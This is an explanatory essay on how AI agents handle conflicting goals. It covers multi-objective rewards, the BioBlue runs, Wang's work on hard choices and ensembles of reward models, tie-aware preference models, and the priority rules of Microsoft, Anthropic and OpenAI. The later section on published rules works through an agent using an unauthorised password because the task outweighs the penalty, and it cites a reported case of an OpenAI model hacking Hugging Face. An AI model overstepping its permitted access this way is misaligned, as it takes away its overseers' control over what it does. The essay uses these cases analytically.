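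A single reward can do more if the robot keeps track of its totals. Suppose it counts what it has earned for each bed and, at the end of the summer, receives the product of the two totals as its only reward. Tending both beds then earns 16 and tending only one earns 0, so an ordinary learning agent has reason to tend both. Mertens and colleagues mention a 2023 method that similarly converts problems judged by ESR into single-reward problems by adding information to the state. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which assumes the states stay the same.

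Silver and colleagues therefore have a good answer when each run matters separately, if the designer knows the right formula and the agent can track its totals. They have no such answer for SER, because an expected reward can't rank a coin toss above both of its results, however much memory the agent has. The practical arguments for separate rewards apply in both cases, since Omar may not know his formula in advance and may change his mind about it.

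### Language models with two goals

Developers also have several goals for agents built on language models, such as completing tasks, working efficiently and resisting attacks. *MOAE* (2026) observes that benchmarks measure these properties but generally don't specify how to improve several at once.

*LoCoBench-Agent* (2025), a test of coding agents, combines its comprehension and efficiency scores using the harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. An agent with 0.80 for comprehension and 0.40 for efficiency gets 0.533, while one with 0.65 for both gets 0.650. A plain average would rank them in the same order, at 0.60 and 0.65. But an agent with 0.90 and 0.50 would beat the balanced agent on the plain average (0.70 to 0.65) and lose to it on the harmonic mean (0.643 to 0.650).

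*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could balance two goals on their own. The study used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple text simulations. Each model played every simulation ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received its past choices and a separate reward for each goal, but no combined score.

In one run of a simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided up to ten units per step between two stocks, A and B, which started at 110 and 120. The reward for adding to a stock shrank as the stock grew, and the model was penalized for imbalance between the two. It began with fairly even divisions, then shifted towards A, and from the eleventh step put everything into A. It finished with 1,076 of A and 154 of B. The rewards for adding to the stocks came to about 254 over the whole run, while an even split would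 have earned about 337. The penalty for imbalance was far larger. On the last step alone, the model gained about 0.9 for adding to A and lost 460 for the imbalance.

GPT-4o mini made the opposite choice in another run, finishing with 125 of A and 1,105 of B, even though its instructions included a hint about balancing. The hint improved performance overall but didn't prevent such failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku did much better in one run with the hint, finishing with 659 of A and 571 of B.

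Another simulation tested bounded goals, for which too much is as bad as too little. Each model had to keep two independent levels near a target of 100 while random changes pushed them up and down. Both models could usually control a single level, but with two they often succeeded for a while and then let one move further and further from the target. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini kept increasing one level by larger and larger amounts until it was almost 11,000 above the target. Near the end, it received a reward of 325 for adding 325 units and a penalty of about 110,000.

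These runs show that a model can neglect one of two goals even when it is shown the resulting loss at every step. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected the examples to illustrate types of failure and reported no overall rates. Some runs succeeded throughout. Today's models are also far more capable than the two they tested.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that developers may have trained the models with weighted sums of rewards, which would favour extremes, as equal weights do for Omar's robot. They also suggest that the models simply continued the pattern of their own earlier choices. The gradual shift towards one stock, followed by dozens of identical answers, fits both explanations. Showing a model only the current levels and rewards would help to separate them. If it still neglected one goal without seeing its past choices, copying them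 could not be the reason.

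## A planner that reduces every conflict to one number: telling a tie from a hard choice

Omar knew he wanted both beds tended, so he only needed a rule that ranked the compromise first. Clara has no ranking of her two careers, so a rule has nothing to match. A machine choosing for her would have to recognise that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good. Wang (2026) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents can't do this. Wang calls a choice hard when the agent has a preferential gap between the options.

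One of Wang's two main cases is a self-driving car. At every moment, the car's planner compares several possible paths. It gives each path a cost, which is a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use, and takes the path with the lowest cost. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably. The weights also distribute the risks of driving, since moving away from a cyclist, for example, may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. Nobody claims that the weights are a defensible judgement about who should bear those risks.

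The other case is the allocation of donated livers. Sharing livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients more equal access to them, but it also lengthens transport and increases the risk of organ damage. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used American registry data to simulate hundreds of allocation policies. One policy scores patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance, so once someone has set the penalty, the formula gives a single ranking of patients for each liver. The researchers compared the policies on total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how ill the recipients were. They identified the policies that were no better than some other policy on any measure and worse on at least one, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

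### What a score and a shortlist leave out

The planner always gives one of two paths a lower cost or gives both the same cost. Its ranking is therefore complete by design, and it cannot represent a gap, where neither path is better and the two are not equally good. Wang calls this the Identification Problem.

The liver researchers used Pareto optimisation, which drops an option if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The shortlist doesn't show how the remaining options compare. Wang gives the example of a shopper choosing between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Both bundles make the shortlist, whether the shopper is indifferent between them, has a gap or clearly prefers one. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would also both make the shortlist, because each is better than the other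 on one objective.

An engineer might instead look for hard choices using policy entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability over the options. It is higher for a 50–50 split than for a 10–90 split. But it can be high either because the options are tied, like the donkey's bales, or because the agent doesn't know which is better.

Language models seem to be a counterexample, because a chatbot can describe Clara's choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that the chatbot is predicting what a decision-maker would say and has no stake in either career. This is reasonable for a chatbot giving advice, but less convincing for an agent that books flights or spends money, because that agent does choose between real options. Wang adds that studies of language models' decisions have not distinguished gaps from ties, but this lack of evidence doesn't establish that the models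 can't recognise a gap.

### Three problems for alignment

Wang argues that the Identification Problem makes it harder to align AI agents with human intentions and values, and gives three reasons.

The "blockage problem" arises when no exact weights are correct. Suppose all ethics experts agree that fairness and efficiency both matter, and that many ways of weighting them are permissible. An agent with one exact set of weights then fails to represent what the experts believe. If its weights are among the permissible ones, it will still never choose an option that every permissible weighting ranks below another, but it won't show that the experts would also have accepted other options. Policymakers should know this when they allocate livers, because a different permissible weighting could save different patients. This matters less for a car that has a fraction of a second to choose a path.

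The "untrustworthiness problem" concerns how people feel about such agents. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. If the student had found this easy, we might have thought something was wrong with him, and Wang expects people to feel similarly about a machine that never finds a choice hard. This seems the weakest of the three arguments. An easy decision would suggest that the student didn't care about his mother or about the war, but we can't judge how good a planner's weights are from how quickly it decides. Wang also accepts that people have long relied on ordinary software that can't recognise hard choices.

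The "unreliability problem" concerns training data. If someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, they may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking the choice through. An AI system trained on the choice alone can't tell which. This is Wang's strongest argument, because developers do train models on people's choices. Wang doubts that they could collect better data on a large scale, because few people can reliably distinguish a gap from indifference or uncertainty. But Gerasimou's gift-card experiment detected gaps from people's choices without requiring them to understand the distinction, although it took 50 menus per person.

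### Several reward models instead of one

Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. This ensemble draws on Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that a person can have several permissible rankings. If all the models favour the same option, the agent prefers it. If they all score two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, the choice is hard. Wang has not tested this proposal.

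Suppose a policy of local sharing scores 80 for patient survival and 50 for equal access, while national sharing scores 70 and 65. Three reward models give survival a weight w of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, and give equal access the remaining weight.

| Policy | w = 0.55 | w = 0.60 | w = 0.65 | Compared with national sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National sharing (70, 65) | 67.75 | 68 | 68.25 | |
| Local sharing (80, 50) | 66.5 | 68 | 69.5 | Hard choice |
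| Slightly better local sharing (81, 50) | 67.05 | 68.6 | 70.15 | Hard choice |
| Much better local sharing (84, 50) | 68.7 | 70.4 | 72.1 | Prefers local |
| Another national scheme (70, 65) | 67.75 | 68 | 68.25 | Indifferent |

A planner with only the middle model would report a tie between local and national sharing, and one extra survival point for local sharing would make it choose that policy. The ensemble passes the small-improvement test because all three models score the slightly better local policy above the original, but they still differ on whether it beats national sharing. All three rank it above national sharing only once its survival score exceeds about 82.3.

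Wang's rule doesn't cover a case where some models score the options equally and the rest all score the same option higher. The multi-utility representation of Clara's preferences would count this as a preference for that option, and a designer could add a rule that does the same.

The ensemble also produces very few ties. Let a be the difference between two policies' survival scores and b the difference between their access scores. Suppose two models with different weights, w and v, both score the policies as tied.

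1. Then wa + (1 − w)b = 0 and va + (1 − v)b = 0.
2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (w − v)(a − b) = 0, so a = b.
3. Putting this back into either equation gives a = 0, so b = 0 too.

With two objectives, two policies tie in every model only if they have identical scores on both. The ensemble therefore never counts a loss of survival as exactly balanced by a gain in access. In practice, small errors in trained reward models could hide even these ties. A designer could program the agent to ignore small differences, but this might produce cycles of preference, as it did for Huemer's donor.

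### Who sets the range of weights

The choice between local and national sharing is hard only because the weights range from 0.55 to 0.65. Local sharing would score higher in every model if they ranged from 0.62 to 0.68, and national sharing would if they ranged from 0.50 to 0.58. Whoever sets the range can therefore settle the choice in advance.

If the range shrinks to a single weight, the ensemble becomes an ordinary planner. If it runs from 0 to 1, the models agree on a preference only when one policy is at least as good on both objectives, so the ensemble adds nothing to the Pareto shortlist. Any range in between requires a judgement about which trade-offs are permissible. In liver allocation, this judgement seems to belong to the policymakers who would otherwise choose from the shortlist, and they should see how changing the range would affect the result.

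They could survey the public, but the ensemble might then represent disagreement between people rather than a gap in anyone's preferences. If half the public favoured a weight of 0.55 and half favoured 0.65, the models would disagree even though every individual had a clear preference. A vote or a negotiated compromise might be appropriate in that case.

Engineers who believed in a correct weight but didn't know what it was could build the same three models. Wang says the ensemble differs from robust optimisation, a method for handling this kind of uncertainty, because a hard choice has no single correct weight. But the models' scores are the same in both situations, so the designer must decide which one applies. Further research could reveal the weight only if there is one, as with Clara's summer in a law office.

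### Settling a hard choice

Once the ensemble has found a hard choice, the agent can easily pick an option by tossing a coin or using the middle model. For Wang, though, an agent resolves a hard choice only if it comes to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning anything new about the options. Sartre's student might do this by deciding what kind of person he wants to be. Wang's Resolution Problem is that no known AI agent can revise its objectives in a similar way.

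In the liver example, the agent could come to prefer local sharing by raising its lowest weight above 0.60. A short program could do this by deleting models until all the rest ranked local sharing higher. But that would be another way of picking, unless the agent had some reason to delete those models.

Some AI systems already modify their own reward functions to a limited extent. Wang does not consider them autonomous enough, because the changes follow learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. Human deliberation also depends on habits and upbringing that nobody chose, though Wang replies that people do not usually revise their values under a designer's authority. Who controls the process does differ, but that doesn't show that a designed agent can't deliberate.

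Wang considers three ways to handle a hard choice: refer it to a person, let the agent pick, or build an agent that can resolve it. Chang favours having the machine stop and wait for a person. Wang objects that this would make a self-driving car pointless and possibly dangerous, because driving may involve many hard choices.

Picking is fast, but Wang thinks it may weaken an agent's responsibility for its actions, because a random draw separates the decision from the agent's internal state. This would be a reason to want AI agents to resolve hard choices if they could be morally or legally accountable, though Wang acknowledges that most philosophers seem sceptical that they could. But an agent that can revise its objectives might do so in ways its users would reject, and its decisions would be harder to explain. There may also be some value trade-offs that only people should make.

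Neither of Wang's cases seems to need an agent that resolves hard choices. Policymakers have time to choose a liver policy themselves, and a car's makers can set its rule for picking in advance.

### Why preference data hide the difference

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and selects the better one. A reward model then learns to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' selections. Many reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the formula gives

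P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

A reward difference of about 1.1 means raters should choose the better answer 75 per cent of the time. Equal rewards mean a 50–50 split. The model behind these figures allows only a win for one answer or the other, so raters cannot report a tie (*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, 2019).

Suppose raters split evenly between A and B. They may all be indifferent, half may strongly prefer A and half B, or they may all have a gap and pick arbitrarily. The reward model learns equal scores in each case. A small improvement to one answer can help separate these explanations. If A⁺, a better version of A, beats A 90 per cent of the time, its odds against A are 9 to 1. The odds of A against B are 1 to 1. These odds multiply in the Bradley–Terry model, so A⁺ should also beat B 90 per cent of the time.

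| Why raters split evenly between A and B | How often A⁺ should beat B |
|---|---|
| They are all indifferent | About 90% |
| Half strongly prefer each answer | About 50% |
| They all have a gap and pick at random | About 50% |

If A⁺ beats B only about half the time, the raters were not all indifferent. Asking each rater again could help separate strong preferences from gaps, since raters with strong preferences should keep choosing the same answer. But a rater with a gap might also be consistent, for example by always picking the answer on the left.

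*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises developers for forcing raters to state a preference even when they can't compare the answers, which it says can make a fully rational person look less than rational. It calls the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start". This is a fair objection to the usual preference data, although developers may lose little when several answers would be acceptable.

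### Letting raters report a tie

One way to handle ties is to count each as half a win and half a loss. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that this can work well when the only aim is to estimate strengths. But 100 raters who report no preference then produce the same totals as 50 who choose A and 50 who choose B.

In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson proposed adding a tie as a third possible result. If A and B have strengths a and b, his model gives

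P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)),

where ν controls how common ties are. With ν = 1 and equal strengths, each answer wins a third of the time and the remaining third are ties. If A is four times as strong as B, A wins 57 per cent of the time, B wins 14 per cent and 29 per cent are ties.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies this model and a similar one to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ties are most likely when the difference in reward is small. One justification for such models is that judges may not be able to notice small differences.

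Davidson's model describes near-ties better than gaps because it uses the same ν for every pair. If two answers have equal strengths, it predicts the same rate of ties whether they are almost identical or one is tactful and the other is blunt but more informative. People don't seem to behave this way, since the Toronto students found bets on rectangles harder to rank than bets on squares. A model that let ν vary between pairs could represent this better, but developers would need many more comparisons to estimate it.

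Developers would also need raters to report ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found benefits from including ties in a reward model, but its experiments had no ties labelled by people, because such data are slow and expensive to collect. Even if developers collected them, a single "no preference" button would record indifference and preferential gaps as the same answer.

### Whether language models have complete preferences

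A related question is whether language models have complete preferences of their own. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicited models' preferences, fitted utilities to those preferences, and concluded that the models have coherent value systems that are not just biases from their training data.

This kind of coherence does not show that an agent's preferences are complete, because a fitted utility function ranks every pair of options or scores them as tied. A one-way score, like the careers adviser's for Clara, could fit the agent's clear preferences just as well.

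The small-improvement test would give better evidence. Suppose a language model chooses equally often between funding a library and funding a clinic, and chooses a slightly larger library over the original 90 per cent of the time. If it chooses the larger library over the clinic only 55 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe its choices. The tester would have to vary the wording and order of the options to check that neither explained the result.

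Wang doubts that behaviour alone can distinguish a gap from equality or uncertainty. A test like this could count against equality, but a model that is unsure which project is better might produce similar results. Wang also objects that studies of language models' economic rationality assume completeness, so they can't provide evidence for it.

### How published rules rank a model's goals

Some AI developers publish rules for what a model should do when its goals conflict. In September 2026 Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the Code takes precedence over the policies of the business that deploys a model, which in turn take precedence over the user's instructions. Neither the business nor the user can override the Code's requirements for human control or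 its absolute constraints, such as the ban on helping with biological weapons.

Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it can't complete it without breaking Microsoft's Code. Suppose an agent could finish a job worth 10 by using a password it isn't permitted to use, or finish part of the job, worth 6, with its authorised access. If the designer subtracted 3 for breaking the rule, the agent would use the password, because 7 is more than 6. A penalty of 20 would prevent this, but not if the job were worth 50. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent does the part worth 6 however valuable the whole job is, and stops if it can achieve nothing with its authorised access. The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models* links the rule to an incident in which an OpenAI model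 hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

A rule of this kind gives the lower goal more influence than poverty relief had on Huemer's donor, who considered it only in exact ties. Plans that are certain to comply with the rule are equally compliant, so the agent chooses among them by the value of the task. Prohibitions also conflict less often than promises like Nora's, because an agent can usually obey every prohibition at once by stopping.

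Uncertainty makes this harder, as it does for the absolutist and the skier, because a model may not know whether a request will lead to harm. Microsoft's draft therefore also requires some weighing. Help Net Security reports that the draft tells models to balance the risk of enabling harm against the downside of refusing legitimate requests, considering how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be. These considerations have no obvious common unit, so a model could still face a hard choice between helping and refusing.

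The priorities Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 put safety first, then ethics, then the company's guidelines, then helpfulness. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* explains that Anthropic puts safety first because current models may have flawed values or mistaken beliefs and people need to be able to correct them, not because it thinks safety ultimately matters more than ethics.

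OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on weighing goals together. In October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, but the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the values often conflict, so the document has to rely on trade-offs. The Spec still keeps its absolute prohibitions and its order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users.

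None of these documents guarantees how a model will behave. Microsoft has not yet trained its models on the draft, and NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft admits written objectives alone cannot ensure alignment. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec. Wang adds that training on written principles still settles trade-offs through a combined reward. If so, a rule that is absolute on paper may become only a large penalty in training, and a valuable enough task could outweigh it.

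The updated Spec also tells models to ask for clarification when they need it. A model planning a holiday could ask whether the user prefers Lisbon or Barcelona. If the user had no preference, the model could pick one, or describe both in more detail and let the user decide.
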